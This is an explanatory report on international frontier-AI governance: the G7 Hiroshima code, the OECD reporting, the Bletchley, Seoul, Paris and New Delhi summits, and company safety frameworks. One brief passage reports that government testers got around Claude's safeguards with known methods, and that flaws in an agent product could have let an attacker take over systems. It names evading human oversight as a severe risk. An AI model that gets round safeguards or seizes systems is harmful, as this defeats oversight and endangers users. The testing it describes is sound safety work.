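At first, nobody kept track of who followed the code. In February 2024, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* noted that companies had not signed up to it, although they had signed up to voluntary commitments in individual countries. The following month, G7 ministers meeting in Trento, Italy, promised a way to monitor it and gave the job to the OECD. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a questionnaire that summer, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima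 Process*.

The OECD launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists thirteen companies that had committed to taking part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Each organisation answered 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from risk evaluation and security to content labelling and work on social problems. Most questions were open-ended, with no limit on length. The OECD publishes every report in full and expects a new one each year.

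The framework's definition of an advanced AI system is even broader than the code's and would include a spam filter. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the OECD uses the term for machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions.

In May 2026 the OECD introduced version 2.0, which it designed partly to attract smaller companies. This version has separate questions for those who develop models, those who build applications and those who use them, and it covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence (OECD, 2026).

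By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, counting repeat reports separately.

| Country | First round, February to December 2025 | Second round, since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
| Countries outside the G7 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** |

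France held the G7 presidency in 2026, which probably explains its rise from none to ten. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea reported in both rounds. The Paris transport operator RATP joined in the second.

Neither Meta nor xAI is among the named organisations, although Meta helped design the questionnaire, as did the French developer Mistral. Mistral was also one of more than 50 organisations that pledged in May 2026 to use the new version, but only about 20 of them had a report on the list by the end of November. The framework therefore includes many organisations that have never trained a frontier model and leaves out some companies that have.

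### What the reports contain

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) analysed the first 20 reports and found that larger technology companies generally had more advanced methods, particularly for assessing risks to society as a whole. Many organisations red-teamed their own systems or used AI tools to test other AI. Most told users when they were dealing with AI, but few outside the large companies used technical markers such as watermarks.

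According to the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, developers of highly capable models reported using capability thresholds. The G7 set no thresholds of this kind, and each company chose its own.

Bogen and colleagues examined 24 reports and surveyed 110 people who work on AI. Their review came from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research organisations. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers has since joined Amazon's cloud business.

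They found the reports hard to compare. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information about particular models, and only one focused on models. A reader looking for a specific frontier model's safety test results would often have had to look elsewhere.

### Criticisms and replies

Bogen and colleagues describe most answers to the questionnaire as high-level and difficult to verify. Few organisations separated what they already did from what they planned, and reports rarely included figures such as error rates to show that tests worked. Some leading developers, which had the staff to answer in detail, mostly referred readers to documents they had already published. About a third of reports relied heavily on outside links, whose contents can change. These weaknesses came partly from the questionnaire itself,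 because many questions asked whether an organisation did something but not how.

*Unmitigated?* (2026), a paper on how large companies respond to AI risks, points out that a company could describe its risk management process without naming any risk it faces. The paper describes version 2.0 as an improvement but argues that companies should state which measure addresses which risk. Reporting against a fixed list of measures would make the answers comparable between companies and over time.

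The OECD does not verify the substance of any report. Under its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check only that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The OECD can remove an organisation from its public list for giving false information or acting against its own report. Nobody at the OECD looks for such cases, so an outsider would normally have to discover them.

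Defenders reply that stricter checks would drive companies away. When Ema and colleagues showed participants a sample ranking of the reports, some objected strongly. The OECD's summary records the argument that rankings could punish honest companies, because a company that admits a weakness would score worse than one that hides it. Ema and colleagues think outside audits are useful but belong in a separate scheme. Their interviews may overstate support for the framework because they included only companies that had chosen to report, seven Japanese and four American.

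Another defence is that writing a report is useful in itself. Many people Ema and colleagues interviewed said the work had made departments coordinate and had clarified who was responsible for what. Business customers can also use the reports to choose between suppliers.

These replies are persuasive if the aim is for companies to learn from each other, but much weaker if governments want to know whether a powerful model is safe, because a dangerous company could stay out or describe its precautions in general terms. Bogen and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, keeping reporting voluntary but having companies state which parts of their reports an independent auditor has checked. Governments could also favour companies with good reports when they buy AI systems.

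### The Friends Group and later summits

In May 2024 Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group to win support beyond the G7. It began with 49 countries and regions and had grown to 57 countries and one region by January 2026. Members support the principles, but joining does not oblige them to pass any law. They adopted an action plan in Tokyo in March 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*.

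Bogen and colleagues found that organisations in 13 of these countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, could not use the reporting framework because it was open only to those in places with certain ties to the OECD's work on AI. Their governments had endorsed principles that their own companies had no official way to report on.

No later G7 summit appears to have produced a narrower definition of advanced systems. In Apulia, Italy, in June 2024, G7 leaders reaffirmed their support for the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Their statement on AI from Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025 focused on helping governments and small businesses use it and on meeting its energy demand.

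G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI in Evian, France, in June 2026, iTnews reported. President Trump had used the same phrase in an executive order earlier that month. In October, the digital ministers agreed to consider common methods of assessing AI risks, which suggests that, three years after the code, the members still had no shared test for deciding which models were dangerous.

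### Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom

Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom have no compute threshold in law and no binding legal definition of a frontier model.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa report that Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed a law in February 2024 aimed at advanced foundation models with a significant effect on society. The law parliament passed in May 2025 covers AI technology in general instead. Its main purpose, as its title indicates, is to promote research and use, and it sets no fines.

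The law took full effect in September 2025, when the government set up an AI Strategy Headquarters. Officials were still preparing a basic plan and guidelines that November, according to an event summary by Tokyo College (2026), an institute at the University of Tokyo. The Hiroshima code remains the more specific guidance for developers of the most advanced systems. Some of Ema and colleagues' interviewees hoped that governments would link the reporting framework to national laws, so that companies would not have to report the same information twice.

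In 2022, Canada's government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act that concentrated on "high-impact" uses of AI. Whether it covered a system would have depended mainly on what people used the system for, not on its training compute. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

That left Canada with a voluntary code from September 2023 for developers and managers of "advanced generative AI systems", a category that also has no compute threshold. It is more specific than the G7's code about incidents. It calls for a database of incidents reported after a system's release, and for updates to keep the safeguards effective.

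In July 2024 the United Kingdom's new Labour government promised legislation for developers of "the most powerful" AI models. Of the three categories, this one would probably have been the closest to a frontier model in the American or European sense. But the government had introduced no bill by autumn 2026, so the phrase still had no legal definition. British ministers had also been using the term "frontier AI" since the Bletchley Park summit, which opened two days after the G7 published its code. A company such as Cedar could not tell from either phrase whether a future British law would apply to it.

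## What did the Bletchley Park summit agree about frontier AI?

The countries that met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 agreed on a description of frontier AI and promised to keep cooperating on its risks. The description contains no compute threshold, and no country or company took on a legal duty. A smaller group of governments and developers also planned for governments to help test new models before release, but many companies were slow to provide access.

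### Why the United Kingdom called the summit

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, agreed with President Biden in June 2023 that Britain would host the summit, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Sunak gave his reasons for wanting the summit in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), six days before it opened. He said that only the developers were testing whether AI was safe, and he did not think they should be "marking their own homework". He argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and that countries needed a shared understanding of the risks before they could address them together.

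Prime Minister Rishi Sunak did not propose a law. He asked how Britain could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand, and wanted to build up the government's own ability to test models first.

Although some people wanted to exclude China, Sunak invited it because he thought a serious strategy had to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, and the United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the confirmed attendees: 27 governments besides the host, 46 academic and civil society organisations, and 40 companies and industry bodies. The list includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent.

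### The definition in the declaration

According to its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK Government wanted to focus on two kinds of risk: misuse, such as help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems. It expected these risks to come mainly from the most capable general-purpose models and a few specialised systems.

The countries kept both groups in their definition of the "frontier", which the UK Government published in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It covers:

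- "highly capable general-purpose AI models, including foundation models", if they "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models";
- "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm".

The wording leaves unclear whether the comparison with the most advanced models applies to narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or a small set of tasks. It probably applies only to general-purpose models, because the narrow systems appear between dashes in the middle of the sentence. On this reading, a small model for designing viruses could count as frontier AI because of the harm it might cause. If the comparison applied to narrow systems too, somebody would have to decide how a model that only designs proteins could match one that writes essays and computer code.

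The UK Government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, uses the term more narrowly, only for general-purpose models. This leaves out powerful specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. But the paper's diagram of the summit's scope includes a separate category for "narrow AI with dangerous capabilities", such as bioengineering models. Low-risk narrow systems and general models behind the frontier were out of scope. The two documents therefore covered much the same systems and differed mainly in which ones they called frontier AI. President Biden's order, signed two days before the summit, set a lower compute threshold for biological models.

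Neither British document defines the frontier by compute, although the discussion paper describes compute as a main driver of progress and reports that the compute used in training had grown 55-million-fold in a decade. The paper also acknowledges two weaknesses of compute as a measure. Nobody can reliably predict which new abilities more compute will bring, and inexpensive changes can improve a model after training. The government did not present these as its reasons for leaving out a threshold. Sara Hooker, who later criticised compute thresholds, was among the experts who commented on the paper, but it does not represent their views.

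### What a moving definition leaves open

A definition based on the best existing models does not need updating when training becomes more efficient, and it covers models whose abilities come from distillation or from using extra compute for each answer. Cedar, the hypothetical company whose efficient model falls outside California's law, would be at the frontier under this definition if its model were good enough.

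However, as with the G7's code, it is unclear whether the definition changes over time. If "today's most advanced models" means those of November 2023, many models that are now cheap and ordinary would still be frontier models. The word "frontier" suggests instead that "today" moves forward with time. The definition would then have the same drawback as a relative compute threshold, because a dangerous model would stop counting as frontier once others overtook it.

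The countries also named no tests for comparing models, and the declaration gives no way to combine results if one model is best at mathematics and another at biology. Read strictly, "match or exceed" would exclude a model slightly less capable than the best one, which the countries can hardly have intended. No authority decides doubtful cases, although the British government said before the summit that it was working to identify where the frontier was.

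The countries could leave all this unsettled because being a frontier model carried no duties. The EU's AI Act makes a very similar comparison, but heavy duties follow from it, so the Act also sets a compute threshold and has a regulator decide individual cases.

### What was binding, and on whom

| Result | Who took part | What they undertook | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | To cooperate on understanding and reducing risks | None |
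| Safety policies | Six developers at first | To publish their precautions | None from the summit |
| Testing statement | Ten countries, the EU and ten named developers | To work together on testing before and after release | None |
| Safety institutes | The United Kingdom and the United States, separately | To build up government testing | No power to demand a model |
| Report on the science | The countries at the summit | To support the report and nominate experts | None |

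In the declaration, the countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies suited to their own circumstances. They accepted that their approaches might differ, so the United States and the EU could choose thresholds ten times apart and still be consistent with the declaration. The countries also said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged openness about plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities. New Zealand, which was listed as an attendee but was not an original signatory, joined in October 2024.

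In his closing address, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) stressed that both the United States and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration. This was a diplomatic success, since critics had said no agreement with China was possible, but the declaration was also easy to sign. The testing plan required more of governments, and China was not part of it. Sunak described the governments that took part as "like-minded".

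### The companies' safety policies

Before the summit, the British technology secretary asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government published a list of recommended practices in nine areas the same day. One area was "responsible capability scaling", under which a company decides in advance which dangerous capabilities would make it slow down or pause. The government said the list was a point of reference, not a policy companies had to follow.

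In a rapid review, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the six policies with the government's 42 practices. They gave each policy two points for every practice it met and one for every practice it might have met, then expressed the total as a percentage of the maximum 84 points. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

A "maybe" counted as half in these scores, so a company could score 50% without clearly meeting any of the 42 practices. The reviewers also graded what companies had written rather than what they did. Still, the review found that only Anthropic had published a scaling policy and that none of the six companies invited outsiders to examine its training data. Meta lost points mainly on protecting model weights and preventing misuse, which are both difficult for a company that lets people download its models.

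MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) judged that none of the companies' policies were close to adequate, though some were much better than others. It also criticised the UK government for not asking for independent risk assessments.

More companies went on to publish such policies, and by December 2025 twelve had done so, according to an updated version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. But a company can weaken a voluntary policy whenever it likes. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) described new grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. The institute's reviewers found that preparation for existential risks was the weakest category across the industry.

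### The testing statement

On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. It consisted of all the G7 members, Australia, South Korea, Singapore, the EU and ten developers, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports an agreement on "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. The statement the participants agreed on, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is less firm. In it, they "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and governments planned to invest in them "depending on their circumstances".

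The companies' clearest promise in the summary was to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. They did not say how long before release testers would get a model, whether testers would see it without its safeguards, or what would happen if the model did badly in the tests.

The statement also gave the main role to the country where the developer is based. Governments were to ensure that outsiders evaluated models "developed within their countries" and to share the results, where they safely could, with countries where the models would be used. Because most of the leading developers were American, the British institute depended heavily on their goodwill and on cooperation with the United States. Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says* reported that the agreement was voluntary and that Sunak expected binding requirements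 would eventually be needed.

### The British and American institutes

The British AI Safety Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up earlier in 2023 with an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth led the taskforce and stayed on to lead the institute. Its first milestone was to have its evaluations ready for the models due in 2024. By its launch, the institute had agreed to work with its American counterpart and the government of Singapore, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

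At the same time, the United States created its own AI Safety Institute within NIST, the federal standards agency. Its budget was much smaller, with $10 million allocated in March 2024.

Both institutes have since changed their names and priorities. In February 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute. Observers took this to mean it would not work on problems such as biased algorithms, although the British government had promised at Bletchley that the institute would explore every risk from bias to loss of control. In June 2025 the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and his department also gave the centre the job of resisting burdensome foreign rules. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards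 for Super Intelligence, and the administration planned to move three of its officials to the White House.

### Did companies let governments test their models?

In April 2024 Politico reported that many AI companies had not given governments access to their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that many were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common rules and procedures. The request was reasonable, because companies would otherwise have to repeat similar tests in several countries, but it also gave them an excuse to wait. That month the two governments agreed to cooperate and carry out at least one joint test.

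Access improved after that, and the best-documented cases involve Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic gave the British institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and the institute shared its results with the American one. In August both companies signed agreements to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release later that year.

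In these tests, American testers got around the upgraded Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases, using publicly known methods. The institutes called their results preliminary because they had limited time and resources. They also had no authority to delay a release.

The cooperation continued under the new American president. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the renamed American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take control of systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

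The US executive order of June 2026 gave the National Security Agency a central role in the new voluntary reviews, whereas the institute set up in 2023 was a civilian body with a broader remit. The restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 that month showed that cooperating with the government gave a developer little protection, since government testers had already examined the model, according to Anthropic.

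The testing promise has therefore been partly kept. Governments have examined some leading models before release and found weaknesses, but a company can still decide which models to share and when. The public record is too incomplete to show what proportion of frontier models any institute tested before release.

### The science report and the proposals left for later

Sunak wanted an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The countries at the summit agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, and the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead the writing. The countries would nominate experts to advise him but did not have to act on his conclusions. This work resulted in the *International AI Safety Report*.

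Participants also raised more ambitious ideas, which the host's summary leaves to later summits. Several wanted to give the voluntary commitments a legal basis. Some suggested that governments should presume models dangerous, perhaps once they reached certain capability thresholds, until their developers had proved them safe. This would have gone well beyond a compute threshold that only triggers reporting. Another proposal was for governments to test models early in training, so that capability tests would be less likely to come too late. Some also suggested that governments might limit how often a model may fail.

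### Criticisms and the organisers' replies

Some critics thought the summit viewed risk too narrowly. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British service that supplies journalists with scientists' comments, objected that the focus on frontier AI left out task-specific systems, which were far more common and raised most of the same problems. The organisers replied that the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and national governments were already working on wider harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, and that the summit should not duplicate their work. Hogarth added that the most capable models could bring increased risk. Avoiding duplication is a fair reason to hold a specialised meeting, but it depends on the other bodies doing their part. Many participants at Bletchley wanted governments to tackle present harms as urgently as frontier risks.

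Others thought that Sunak left companies too much freedom. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), rejected the claim that AI was too poorly understood to regulate, arguing that researchers had spent years studying its social and ethical risks. Sunak replied that governments should move quickly, without laws at first. The slow start to testing supports the critics, because nobody could require a reluctant company to take part.

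The guest list was also controversial. Less than two weeks before the summit, Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) complained that the government would not say who was coming. Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* recounts that non-profits and trade unions criticised the list in an open letter to Sunak on 30 October, which the Open Rights Group, Connected by Data and the Trades Union Congress coordinated. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, had explained that the venue was small and he wanted a focused discussion among about 100 people. About 150 people eventually came.

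The government also said that a wider range of people could contribute at four official events before the summit. It invited some prominent critics of present-day AI to the summit itself, including the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute. But the published list includes no trade unions, and the government had left the potential for mass automation to other forums.

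## What became of the Bletchley agenda at the later summits?

The Bletchley Park summit left later meetings to decide at what point a model is too dangerous to build or release. In Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to define that point for their own models, and governments planned to develop a shared definition. Most of the companies published something, but the governments appear never to have finished. The summits after Seoul turned to investment and wider access to AI.

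### What the companies promised in Seoul

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included the large American developers, Mistral from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia had also joined by February 2025, which brought the total to 20.

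AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that have a wide range of abilities and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition is close to the Bletchley one, but it leaves out specialised systems, such as a tool that only designs viruses. It contains no compute threshold.

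Suppose a company decides that it would never accept a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Under the commitments, it should:

1. publish this threshold in a safety framework and explain how it chose it;
2. test its models before release, and during training where appropriate, to see how close they come;
3. add safeguards if a model reaches the threshold, such as changing the model's behaviour or protecting its weights better;
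4. continue only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold.

The strongest promise in the summit documents is that companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard is good enough.

The company itself chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards work. It should seek advice from its home government "as appropriate", and it may withhold information that is commercially sensitive or dangerous to publish. It faces no penalty for breaking the promise, and it can change its approach later if it publishes its reasons.

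The thresholds can be based on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the way people use the model or "other relevant risk factors". Compute is not on the list, though the last phrase could cover it. Whichever basis a company chooses, it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### The thresholds that governments planned

On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed on the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024). China attended the session but did not join the statement (MLex, *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit*, 2024). Only the ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing plan at Bletchley signed the leaders' declaration.

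The ministers planned to develop shared thresholds for when a frontier AI model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without added safeguards, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. Their examples included helping someone make biological or chemical weapons and evading human oversight. They wanted proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

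The two Seoul documents are linked because the companies' commitments call for thresholds that align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party. If ministers had agreed that a certain amount of help with a pathogen was a severe risk, a company with a much looser threshold would have had to explain why. Without such an agreement, each company's threshold can be compared only with those of its competitors.

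Ministers had planned to agree on a set of thresholds, but no government or summit appears to have published one, at Paris or since. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) describes the companies' thresholds as ad hoc and fragmented. It proposes a procedure for turning them into numerical minimum standards that an auditor could check, while leaving any company free to be stricter.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares companies' frameworks, which clearly differ. The versions below date from 2025.

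| Company | Levels | What happens at the higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, Critical | High requires safeguards and security controls; Critical halts development until they meet a stricter standard |
| Meta | Moderate, High, Critical | High means no release; Critical means stopping development |
| Anthropic | AI Safety Levels 1 to 3, with higher levels not yet defined | Level 3 requires stronger security, stricter conditions for release, or both |
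| Nvidia | Scores from 1 to 5 | A score of 5 requires a detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee |
| Cohere | Low to very high, by likelihood and severity of harm | Extra precautions depend on how a customer uses the model |

Companies can attach different consequences to the same risk rating. OpenAI can release a model it rates "High" once it has adequate safeguards, whereas Meta's framework prohibits releasing a model at that level. A government therefore could not find out which models need attention just by asking every company for its "High" models.

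### Who kept the promise

The companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their frameworks. That month the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16 had not kept every part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The group named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them.

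By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI developers manage risk.

| Record by December 2025 | Signatories, with SaferAI's scores |
|---|---|
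| Published a safety framework (12) | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Amazon 18%, Microsoft 18%, Nvidia 16%, xAI 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10%, Cohere 8% |
| Published something narrower (2) | IBM, a summary of its existing practices; Samsung, a framework for AI that runs on its devices |
| Published no framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

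Stelling and colleagues took their 65 criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them, and who is responsible. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological threats. One researcher proposed each score, and at least two others checked it.

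Anthropic scored 82% in the review of company policies before Bletchley and 34% in SaferAI's, but the lower score doesn't mean its policy got worse. The earlier review used the British government's list of practices, while SaferAI used a standard it describes as aspirational, drawn from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents.

It is more useful to compare companies with what their competitors already promise. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap was largest for the criteria on responsibility, where companies could mostly borrow arrangements such as internal audits and risk committees from other industries. Seven of the 12 companies did not mention internal audit.

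The most serious weakness for the Seoul plan is the thresholds. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. This falls short of the Seoul requirement that it be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Companies did better at explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, and ten scored 50% or more on that criterion. But most said only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. None promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

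These scores cover only documents, so a careful company that publishes little gets a low score, while one that makes detailed promises and ignores them gets a high one. The researchers also assessed whether a framework included a process, not the quality of that process. They disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

There is some evidence that the frameworks affected what companies did. In 2025 several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had reached one of their thresholds, and they added stronger safeguards as a precaution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these cases but also notes that outsiders have rarely checked whether companies follow their frameworks. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the companies themselves.

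The list of signatories also has gaps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* claims that all frontier companies adopted the Seoul commitments, but Stelling and colleagues point out that Alibaba and DeepSeek, both leading Chinese developers, did not. Cedar, the hypothetical company with an efficient model, could be at the frontier under the Seoul definition and still have no obligation to produce a framework, because it never signed.

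### Frameworks that became weaker

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. They give the example of xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, no longer included them. The order of events doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but someone who read only the final framework would not know that the model had exceeded them.

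Anthropic made the best-known change. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it had promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the pledge to stop development whenever adequate safeguards were missing. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions.

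Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. This is a real problem, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* similarly argues that one company's precautions are less effective if its competitors don't take comparable ones. Anthropic's reasoning is also an argument against any promise a company makes alone. Competition is strongest among developers at the frontier, so the promise would lapse in the situation Anthropic made it for.

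Whether the change breaks the Seoul commitments is debatable. The promise not to develop a model "at all" without adequate safeguards is hard to reconcile with a policy of continuing without them when a rival is close. But the Seoul text lets companies revise their approach to every numbered commitment, including that one, as long as they publish their reasons, as Anthropic did. On this reading, a company may weaken its policy if it does so publicly.

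Stelling and colleagues identified a related risk before Anthropic's change. Several companies judge a new model by how much danger it adds to that from models already available. If one company releases a risky model, the next such model adds less, so standards could decline across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. Thresholds agreed by governments would have helped, because they would not change with each competitor's release.

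### Paris: from safety to action

The third summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. France called it the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety" that the British had used. Ministers had hoped to discuss severe-risk thresholds there, but the subject had become marginal. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that speakers emphasised the benefits of AI over its risks, which raised doubts about the future of the Seoul commitments.

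Investment received much of the attention. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, and the European Commission presented a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. The final statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, covered access for poorer countries, energy use, jobs and competition. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India.

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, apparently for different reasons. The American government did not explain its decision in detail, but Vice President J. D. Vance warned in his speech that too much regulation could cripple the industry, and criticised foreign rules that burden American companies. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found it too vague about global governance and too weak on national security.

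The British government, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, objected partly because the Paris statement contained too little about the kind of danger that Bletchley was called to discuss. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar complaint and called Paris a missed opportunity. Anthropic benefits from being seen as the careful AI company, but the British government had no such commercial reason to object.

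### New Delhi: who was there and what they signed

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It lasted six days and drew hundreds of thousands of people, according to TIME, compared with about 150 at Bletchley. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations initially endorsed the declaration. Later endorsements brought the total to 92. The United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom all supported the declaration, according to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

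The declaration has seven themes, including wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, and skills. Another is secure and trusted AI, which the countries described as a foundation for public trust and economic benefits. The declaration refers to voluntary projects, such as sharing research resources between countries, but contains no concrete commitments. It does not define a frontier model or specify when a model would be too dangerous to release.

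The word "frontier" survived mainly in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which a group of global and Indian AI companies agreed to. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls them a pair of safety commitments, but they differ greatly from the Seoul commitments. Under the first, companies work together on evidence about how people use AI, to help governments make policy, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Under the second, they improve tests of how well AI works in different languages and cultures.

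Both commitments could be useful, and the second has some bearing on safety because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. But neither gives a company a reason to hold back a model. "Frontier" here refers to the companies that signed, not to a level of risk.

American endorsement was a change from Paris. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while still opposing formal global institutions for governing AI. American officials in New Delhi promoted exports of American chips, cloud services and models, which other countries could use to build their own capabilities.

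Switzerland has announced that it will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

### The network of institutes

At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU also agreed to cooperate on AI safety science, in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The UK government says Japan and Singapore had safety institutes by then too.

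The institutes launched a formal network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but did not join as separate members, and Kenya joined without having signed it. China was not a member.

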